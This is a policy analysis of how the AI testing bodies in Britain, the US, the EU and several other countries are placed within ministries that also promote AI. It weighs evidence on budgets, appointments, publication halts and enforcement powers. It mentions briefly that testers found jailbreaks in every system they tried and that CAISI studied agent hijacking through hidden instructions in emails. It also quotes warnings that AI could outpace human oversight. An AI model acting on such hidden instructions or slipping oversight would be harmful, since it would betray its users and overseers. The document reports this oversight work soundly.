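### Five ways to influence a testing body

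If an AI testing body lacks statutory independence, its parent ministry can influence it through its budget, its head, its tasks, its publications and its standing with other departments. The ministry may also have legitimate reasons to use any of these, so cutting the body's budget or dismissing its head is weak evidence of interference by itself.

| Lever | What the ministry can do | Evidence that promotion had bent oversight | Innocent explanation to rule out |
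|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Cut money or tie it to particular work | A cut soon after an unwelcome finding, while spending on promotion rises | Cuts across the whole government |
| Appointment of the head | Choose, replace or dismiss | The head leaves after a dispute over a finding | Ordinary turnover |
| Task list | Add or remove subjects | Testers must stop studying a risk because the subject annoys developers | A real change in the risks |
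| Clearance of publications | Delay, edit or withhold | Drafts are harsher than final reports, or bad results take longer to appear | National security or trade secrets |
| Standing with other departments | Decide who hears from the testers, and when | Ministers back a product without seeing a relevant test result | The testers were late or unconvincing |

The best evidence would be emails and drafts, like those the House committee obtained on the 737 MAX. Nobody has published anything comparable about AISI, so the British case rests on public events.

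### Money and appointments

The government does not appear to have punished AISI through its budget. Transformer's comparison with CAISI put that budget at a little under $90 million a year. In October 2026, two months after AISI's embarrassing report on Mythos 5, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million but did not say over what period.

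As part of the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI will not receive these credits, but accepting them gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it tests.

British ministers have less of a conflict than American ones in one respect, because the models that worry AISI most are American and a harsh finding doesn't hurt a leading British company. But Britain wants American investment. Narayan told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the government had helped bring in more than £28 billion of private investment for its AI growth zones, areas where data centers get planning permission faster. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, pointed out that many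 of the beneficiaries were American companies. A minister might therefore worry that an embarrassing test result would put an American company off building a data center in Britain. There is no public evidence that anyone at AISI has softened a finding for that reason.

Appointments have mixed the two tasks more visibly. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Narayan credited her with both building up AISI and establishing AI growth zones. Leung stepped back for personal reasons and is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce.

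This overlap could help safety, because a tester who sees the prime minister regularly can deliver bad news without going through a business ministry. It could also make a tester who has persuaded a company to build in Britain reluctant to publish flaws in that company's model. The multitask model would predict some shift of effort towards the growth zones, because a prime minister can see them much more easily than a jailbreak that was fixed before it caused harm.

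Britain also has a small pool of people who advise ministers, run public bodies and work for AI developers, and moving AISI to another department would not change that. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA does not test models for the government, so the case applies to AISI only by analogy.

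### Did the new name change the work?

The 2025 renaming of AISI is the clearest case of a minister changing its tasks. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services, and so presented the company as both a partner in growth and a subject of testing. In a statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025), Kyle introduced the change by describing the government's plan for AI-led prosperity and argued that none of it was possible without dealing with AI's risks.

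Narayan gave two other reasons in February 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that AI had growing implications for national security and that the name probably helped attract certain kinds of staff. He had not been the minister at the time and was passing on what he had heard.

Security concerns seem to explain the change better than a wish to promote AI. The government told AISI to concentrate on cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, and AISI's work on these subjects has since embarrassed developers most, so the government is unlikely to have been trying to spare them. AISI has also kept studying whether people could lose control of AI systems. Dropping bias as a subject may have pleased some developers, and it certainly suited a British government trying to get on with the Trump administration,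 but neither motive is documented.

### Could AISI publish what ministers disliked?

AISI has been able to contribute to unwelcome warnings from inside DSIT in at least two cases. In one, AISI and DSIT worked with outside experts on *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report that warned AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". By then, ministers had been refusing for a year to give AISI legal powers. When an MP read the warning out in July 2026, Narayan replied that this was one of several scenarios and fairly unlikely, but worth taking seriously because of its impact. A department focused on promoting AI would probably have removed the warning if it had full control of its testers.

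The other case is AISI's December 2025 report. Onwurah reminded Narayan that the testers had found jailbreaks for every system they tried. This finding was bad publicity for companies that Britain hoped would invest there.

AISI's best-known warning is weaker evidence of independence because the prime minister helped publicize it. On November 29, 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. They believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The prime minister's office published the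 letter, as did AISI, under the heading *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

But Burnham wanted the letter public. He was preparing to host the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and hoped to reach an agreement there on controlling AI. A warning that supports the prime minister's plans would pass even a strict clearance process. The letter is better evidence of AISI's standing, since its directors now write directly to the prime minister.

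### Standing in government and Parliament

AISI seems well connected inside government. Narayan told MPs that it shares what it learns with the intelligence agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, and that it talks to Ofcom about online safety. These links began under DSIT, so the institute did not need to leave a technology ministry to get its findings to other public bodies.

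AISI's dealings with Parliament have gone less smoothly. In the September 7 letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked in July for a meeting and had no confirmation until that week. The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Byrne wanted the evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce.

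This was more likely the result of confusion than of a wish to avoid questions. The request came in the month when the government abolished AISI's department, and some former DSIT staff still did not know in September where they would work. The reorganization also left a gap in oversight, because Byrne's committee exists to examine the business department and its associated bodies, while AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office. A body with its own statute would normally have to report to Parliament at fixed times, so MPs would not have to depend on its availability.

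### The law on compulsory testing

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said a bill would turn the developers' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, with more freedom from ministers. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict AI laws, wrote that the government's response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan had also promised the institute a statutory role.

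Ministers then gradually stopped mentioning the plan. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that AI was "the defining opportunity of our generation" and that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, but did not mention powers for AISI. By December an MP lamented, in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), that no AI bill would come in that session. The government's next list of proposed laws, announced in May 2026, included a bill to help businesses try out new products under relaxed rules. A minister later cited that bill, in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), as proof that regulation and growth need not conflict.

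Regulating AI at the point of use makes sense for many products, because a health regulator, for example, knows more about diagnosis than a general AI regulator would. But this approach does little about a model that helps someone build a weapon, because that user isn't a hospital or a bank with a regulator. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked in February which British regulators could block a risky AI system before its release, Narayan could cite only the legal conditions on automated decision-making.

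Narayan argued that Britain didn't need a law because it already had what a law was supposed to achieve. He told Byrne's committee on July 8 that no country outside the United States had comparable early access to the main closed models, and that Britain had it as a result "of capability, not statute". He did not rule out legislation, but thought that anyone who wanted to change a working system should show that the change would improve it. He also called the access "very tenuous". Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, objected that AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Maynard asked whether Britain could stop a model from being released, Narayan agreed that it could not.

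Within two months Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. That undercut the claim that skill alone was enough, but ministers did not conclude that a law was needed. On November 18 Byrne's committee, now renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee to match the new department, listed ten gaps in British safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of any legal power to get access to models. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law on television on December 6. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his argument that a law in Britain alone could restrict the country's access to technology developed abroad. His remarks followed a week of warnings about AI from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any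 one country could pass'* (2026).

Reynolds's worry is reasonable. Developers could launch late in Britain, or not at all, because it is a much smaller market than the United States. Yet the harm he described is to adoption and growth, and he runs the ministry responsible for both. This is the best British evidence that promoting AI has restricted oversight, but it doesn't show that anyone tampered with a test. Elected ministers openly chose not to give the testers more power, and they could have made the same choice if AISI had been fully independent.

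### How five other governments arranged it

Japan put its AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The same ministry housed NISA, the nuclear regulator that failed to act on the tsunami risk at Fukushima. The AI institute cannot license or forbid anything, so the effects of its failure would be less direct. Japan's AI act of 2025 is mainly a promotion law, and its full title refers to the promotion of AI research, development and use. Its safety provisions let the government investigate misuse that violates people's rights and give firms guidance, but the act contains no fines. The act also set up a headquarters under the prime minister to direct AI policy, so the final decisions are made above the economy ministry.

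South Korea is the only one of the five with a statute that provides for its institute. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory, and the AI Basic Act allows the science minister to operate it. The statute therefore confirms the ministry's control rather than making the institute independent. A tester who finds a serious fault in a company's system works for the same minister as the official who gave the company a grant and the one who would fine it.

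India announced its institute in January 2025 as part of the IndiaAI Mission, a Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology program that also pays for computing power and supports start-ups. No separate law established the institute. The ministry coordinates the work, but universities and other partners do much of the research. This gives the institute many experts cheaply but makes it hard to tell who would insist on publishing a bad result. Narayan told MPs that India's priority was getting small, practical models to very large numbers of people. Under such a strategy, a tester has less reason to worry about offending frontier developers and more reason to worry about slowing down a popular public service.

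Canada's institute opened in November 2024 under Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry ministry, with C$50 million over five years. It also has no statutory basis. A proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have made the same ministry responsible for binding rules, with a commissioner inside it to help enforce them. Critics objected that a ministry that promotes AI should not also regulate it. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so the arrangement was never tried.

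In May 2024, Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing body at Nanyang Technological University that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had helped to fund. Singapore has no general AI law. University researchers have careers outside government and need to publish, so they may be harder to silence than civil servants. But IMDA, which also promotes the industry, can influence them by deciding what to fund.

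### Why did they nearly all choose such a ministry?

Speed was probably the strongest practical reason for putting AI testing inside an existing ministry. A minister can open a unit there within weeks, using the ministry's lawyers, payroll and computing contracts, while an independent agency usually needs a law. Britain wanted an institute in time for its own summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to work towards a network of such institutes, which gave governments without one a reason to hurry. Singapore designated an existing research center as its institute.

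Technology and business ministries also had the right staff and contacts, because their officials were already negotiating with AI developers over data centers and chips. A justice or health ministry would have had to build both from scratch. Because the institutes had to ask companies for access, it helped that the request came from a department the companies wanted good relations with.

The political reasons are harder to document. Ministers like to say that safety and growth support each other, which is easier when one department handles both. Narayan told the human rights committee that people too often think of the two as a trade-off. A testing unit without powers also lets a government respond to public worry about AI without frightening investors. And a technology minister is reluctant to give the most prominent part of the job to a colleague.

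The practical reasons explain why these bodies started inside ministries better than they explain why they stayed there. By 2026 AISI had its own experts and relationships with developers, and could have survived outside a ministry. Japan and South Korea both passed AI laws after opening their institutes, but neither used its law to make its institute independent.

In 2025, France instead gave a leading role to the prime minister's defense and security secretariat, although its economy ministry shares the work. A security department has less reason to protect AI companies' sales, but intelligence officials may want to keep a flaw secret so that they can use it, and they are used to publishing very little.

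## How did the US AI safety institute change when innovation became part of its task?

The institute kept testing models after the Commerce Department added innovation to its task in 2025, and more developers signed agreements with it. But its published reports on particular models switched from American systems to Chinese ones. It had more setbacks in 2026, when the White House removed a new director, had an announcement deleted and told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations. Secrecy, rivalry between offices and distrust of Anthropic explain the 2026 setbacks better than the innovation task does.

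### From safety to standards

The institute opened inside NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described plans in March 2024 that centered on reducing the risks of AI models, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. The plans included watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can identify it. By early 2025 the institute had published test results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and NIST had put out a second draft of the institute's guidelines for public comment.

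Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint did not fit the institute, which had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

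CAISI kept much of the testing work, and was still expected to make voluntary agreements with developers and look for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its foreign work changed more, because the institute under Kelly had talked to allied governments about a level playing field for companies, while CAISI was expected to argue against any of their regulations that burdened American firms.

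Some harms also dropped out of NIST's wider work. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. Britain similarly dropped bias from its institute's work that year.

### Five focus areas

In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI:

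- supporting the spread and adoption of AI in the American economy
- shaping the international environment so that other countries adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The first two are promotion, and the fourth is closest to what the institute did under Kelly. Promotion also influenced the choice of tests. NIST planned to use its talks with health, finance and education firms to draw up a list of CAISI evaluations that would lower barriers to adoption.

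A test chosen to reassure buyers can still give accurate results. If hospitals avoid a model because nobody knows how often it misreads a prescription, measuring its error rate helps them decide whether to use it. But such tests will cover the risks that buyers worry about, and the most serious risks of AI fall mostly on other people.

The security work continued and in some ways improved. Before the renaming, the institute had built an imitation of Google's office software to study hijacking, in which instructions hidden in an email or document take control of an AI agent, and it published its first results in January 2025. CAISI later built a system that generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them to find stronger ones, to measure how much effort it takes to break each model. NIST noted that benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt.

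CAISI also chaired a government taskforce on AI and national security. The taskforce included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks.

The multitask model predicts that adoption work drew staff away from testing. That may have happened, since a center of about 30 people can't do much in five areas at once. But it isn't clear how the staff divided their time, and the list of projects gives no sign that testing shrank.

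### Reports on Chinese models

CAISI published its first major model report under its new name in September 2025. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the report compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better on nearly all of them. The DeepSeek models were also far easier to hijack and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.

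Lutnick used the safety findings to promote American AI products. In NIST's announcement, he said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted.

The later reports on particular models were also about Chinese ones: DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. One reason is that the AI Action Plan called for evaluations of Chinese models. Another is that these models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and testers don't need an agreement with the developer. By contrast, CAISI tested unreleased American models under agreements that provided for confidential sharing of results. But the institute also had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and it still published what it found.

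CAISI's measurements don't look skewed in favor of American industry. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) emphasized a small American lead, which a center trying to flatter that industry would hardly have done. The center judged the Chinese model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about level in hacking with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It also said that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated.

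The innovation task therefore seems to have affected which results the public saw more than the results themselves. That still matters because a hospital choosing between two American models, for example, could learn little from CAISI's public reports about how either model's safeguards fail.

### A director for a few days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, then replaced him within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. According to other accounts, Burns lost the job four days after starting.

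The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The most likely reason is that Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That reason had nothing to do with how strict or lenient a tester Burns would have been.

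Fall resigned in July after three months as head, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote both that Fall had resigned and that, according to public reports, the White House had ousted him. The reason for his departure remains unclear.

### An announcement disappears

On May 5, 2026, CAISI posted the notice of its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on its website. The notice disappeared a few days later. Gold, in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, reported for CNN that the White House had asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign. According to the same report, the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies, although CAISI had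 been chairing such meetings two months earlier.

The most natural explanation for deleting the notice is that White House officials were about to give other agencies the leading role and did not want CAISI to look like the government's main tester. The deletion didn't cancel the agreements, and it protected no technical secret, since the notice described a testing program and the companies that had joined it.

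### The June order

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), he postponed it, saying he disliked parts of it, after reportedly receiving calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days to look at a new model. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows up to 30 days, and developers can decline to take part.

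The order divides the work roughly as follows:

1. The treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA develop a classified way to measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They consult NIST's director, among others.
2. They set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models cross it and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers of those models may give the government early access under a voluntary framework, which officials had to design by August 1.
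4. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

CAISI has a small role in this scheme. Two of the three lead agencies had sat on the taskforce that CAISI chaired, but now they were in charge and CAISI's parent agency was only consulted. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones. Transformer reported in July that the center was expected to have a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards the White House was working on.

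Officials could argue that the order added work CAISI had never led, because CAISI's remit covers unclassified evaluations and the order's benchmarks are classified. Some knowledge about hacking should probably stay secret, and the NSA knows more about network attacks than anyone at NIST. But this doesn't explain why CAISI had to stop publishing the unclassified reports it already produced.

The new arrangement also made it harder to tell who was responsible. MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity* (2026) reported that Democratic senators asked in August how the government was assessing models, just after the deadline for the voluntary framework had passed. They addressed their letter (U.S. Senate (2026)) to six officials, including the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff, but to nobody at CAISI or NIST.

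### What did the publication halt cover?

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the story, the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

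The center still published some reports. It released the GLM-5.2 report on July 17, and on July 23 it and UK AISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's simulated attack, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop working attacks on software.

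The report's text doesn't name the best American models, but the success rates it gives for them match those in the companies' system cards for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who had read those cards could therefore identify the models.

The exceptions partly fit the innovation task, because both reports show American models ahead. But Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the AI Action Plan had asked for them. Those findings had helped promote American AI in 2025, so a body concerned only with promotion would have kept publishing them.

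The center also kept issuing guidance for testers. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it asked on November 24 for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra help that AI gives people with a task. According to NIST, it has also issued advice on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models. Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research are therefore too broad. The public lacks reports on American models, as it did before June.

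| | As the AI Safety Institute, to June 2025 | As CAISI, to May 2026 | Since the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | No announced change |
| Tests before release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public reports on particular models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | DeepSeek models | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
| Public guidance | Draft guidelines | Drafts on evaluation methods and on monitoring after release | Incident response; draft on measuring uplift |

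### Money and staff

The $10 million figure for the center's 2026 budget includes only the money that Congress appropriates each year. Transformer's figure of about $15 million also includes half of a $10 million loan that the center will spend over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology.

The same difference explains why the Associated Press put the US institute's budget at one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer put it at just over one-sixth.

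Adding innovation to its task doesn't seem to have brought the center much money. An unofficial wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, lists the center's initial budget in March 2024 as $10 million. If that is right, its appropriation was still $10 million two years later, although it had been renamed, had agreements with more developers and had taken on adoption. The loan helps, but it will run out. A House bill would raise the yearly amount to $20 million.

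By August 2026 the center had about 30 staff and had lost some of its experts. Transformer had identified Paul Christiano in July as the center's head of AI safety, and Gold later described him as its former senior technical adviser.

### Which changes came from the innovation task?

Innovation explains the changes of 2025 well, but it explains much less of what happened in 2026.

| Change | Likeliest main cause | How good is the evidence? |
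|---|---|---|
| New name and trade tasks, June 2025 | Innovation | Strong: Lutnick said so |
| Model reports turn to China, from September 2025 | Innovation and competition with China | Fair: the AI Action Plan asked for them, but confidentiality also played a part |
| Burns replaced, April 2026 | Distrust of Anthropic | Fair: the department gave no real reason |
| Notice of agreements deleted, May 2026 | Rivalry over who leads | Fair: unnamed sources, but the order fits |
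| Others put in charge of assessing models, June 2026 | Secrecy and rivalry | Good on who gained, weaker on why |
| Reports on models paused, June 2026 | Secrecy and rivalry | Fair: unnamed sources, and the pause had exceptions |

Distrust of Anthropic can't explain much beyond the choice of director. CAISI had renegotiated its testing agreement with the company that spring, and the deleted notice was about three other developers.

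Secrecy better explains the pause in publishing, since a report on which attacks a model can complete might help a criminal choose a model. However, the Kimi K3 report stated that a model readers could soon download would help with attacks on software. Officials may have put competition with China ahead of secrecy, judging that warning buyers away from a Chinese model was worth the risk.

There is plenty of evidence of rivalry, but it comes mostly from unnamed officials involved in it. Some of them told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in which each man's allies thought the other was handling AI badly. The Journal counted the June order as a win for both men. These accounts could be self-serving, but the order's text confirms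 that other agencies gained at CAISI's expense.

OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI the week before the pause, perhaps because it preferred testers it knew to an intelligence agency. Even that motive would not suggest that it wanted the reports to stop. This is some evidence that the innovation task did not cause the pause, because if it had, AI companies would probably have wanted the pause.

The best-argued public request to let CAISI publish also relied on innovation. In a June 26 letter to the White House, Republican senator Ted Budd asked that CAISI be allowed to publish as far as possible (Budd, 2026). He wrote that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The center's task of promoting innovation gave him an argument that a Republican White House might accept, though it works better for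 a report on DeepSeek than for one that embarrasses an American company.

Promoting innovation did weaken oversight in 2026, but mostly through decisions made above CAISI. Trump delayed and narrowed the June order after technology executives reportedly objected, and he could have done the same if CAISI had worked only on safety. The Commerce Department was sometimes harsh with industry. In June, Lutnick signed the letter that imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a harsher step than CAISI's testers could have taken themselves.

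### The third name

As Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*, Trump's "super intelligence" order, signed on September 29, 2026, left existing legal definitions unchanged. Agencies have followed the order unevenly, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). By October 12, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

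The order applied to the whole executive branch, so the renaming is not a judgment on this center. But the name changed more than the order required. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have given "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", whereas the new name also puts innovation before standards and adds "advancing". The tasks on NIST's page for the center are essentially those Lutnick announced in 2025.

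### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had himself invited Cairncross and Kratsios in April to help manage the center. If both officials were right, the department was losing part of its control of the center by October.

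On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the AP that the White House might politicize decisions on cybersecurity and biological weapons, or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

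The critics can point to Cairncross, who had already told the center to stop publishing and would now supervise some of its senior staff. An informal arrangement makes this worse because Congress may have no written rule or formal decision to examine if a finding on an American model becomes milder on its way to the president.

The hopeful view also has some support. CAISI's test results had little influence when people in and around the White House decided to restrict Mythos in June. Those people might listen more to testers who work near them. The center also had little independence to lose, because the Commerce Department already chose its head and had taken down the center's announcement at the White House's request.

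The testers could gain influence over decisions while the public learns less about what they found. By November there was no public evidence that the White House had altered a finding. The extra money had not arrived, and CAISSI's acting director was still running the rest of NIST as well.

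## How does the EU's AI Office enforce rules and promote adoption at once?

The AI Office assigns enforcement and promotion to different units under one director. Its promotion work doesn't seem to have made it lenient with the largest AI developers so far, but it has been able to enforce the rules against them only since August 2, 2026, and the two it has pressed hardest are American. Promotion has more clearly affected the rules themselves. In July 2026, the EU postponed many duties in its AI Act through a law that the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists among its measures for promoting AI.

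The office is an important case because it has powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include those behind chatbots. The Commission can then fine the developer or take the model off the European market.

### Six units, one director

A Commission decision of January 2024 set up the AI Office inside the Commission's digital directorate, DG CONNECT, and assigned its tasks. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gave it its powers. The Act defines the office as a function of the Commission, and the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* adds that any reference to the AI Office means the Commission. Neither text made the office a separate legal body, so the institution that decides on fines is also the one that wants European companies to use more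 AI.

The office opened in June 2024 with five units, whose work EUbusiness described at the time. The European Commission's *European AI Office* now lists a sixth, on health and life science.

| Unit | Main work | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application of the Act; investigations and sanctions | Oversight |
| AI Safety | Risks of the most capable models; evaluations | Oversight |
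| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research and development | Promotion |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Investment and adoption | Promotion |
| AI for Societal Good | Uses such as weather forecasting | Mostly promotion |
| AI in Health and Life Science | Uses in medicine and biology | Mostly promotion |

The heads of all six units report to the office's director. The director reports to the head of DG CONNECT, who reports to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. The first director, Lucilla Sioli, had run the directorate for AI and digital industry, and the Commission formed the office by restructuring an existing unit, as Euronews (2024) reported. The promotion and enforcement staff have separate unit heads but share a director and most of their funding, so their functions are not fully separate. The 2024 decision also has no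 rule to stop the promotion units from borrowing enforcement staff, though the multitask model offers a reason to include one.

Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that just over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the advocacy group Pour Demain thinks the office needs at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

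The safety unit also had no permanent head until December 2025, a year and a half after the office opened, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission launched two large promotion plans during that vacancy. This could mean the Commission put promotion first, but it also recruits slowly and competes with AI companies for the few people who could do the job.

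### From a question to a fine

The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. A case against the developer of such a model can go through four steps:

1. The Commission asks for documents and information under *Article 91* of the Act. It can fine a company that gives false or misleading answers.
2. If the documents are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows that it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
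3. The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can make any promises from that dialogue legally binding. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and lets it see the file and reply.

Detailed procedures for the evaluations and fines took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover how developers must technically provide access to their models, so the office, unlike UK AISI, doesn't depend on developers' goodwill.

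The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). (The €35 million maximum mentioned earlier is for uses of AI that the Act bans.) A developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it in the EU, could be fined up to €600 million, or about eight weeks of its European sales. Taking the model off the European market for longer than that would cost the developer more than the fine.

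Withdrawing a model would also hurt the European hospitals and manufacturers that had built products on it, whereas a fine would leave their service running. An office that promotes adoption therefore has more reason to hesitate over a withdrawal than a fine. That hesitation could be dangerous if a model is already causing harm, because a fine doesn't stop the harm.

### How has the office used its powers?

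The rules began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year, the office instead held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, called the office's approach in that period very cooperative. His firm represents developers, so he saw this from their side.

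According to Mätzler, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates them to September 1 and reports more than 30 recipients. The requests covered safety, security and copyright.

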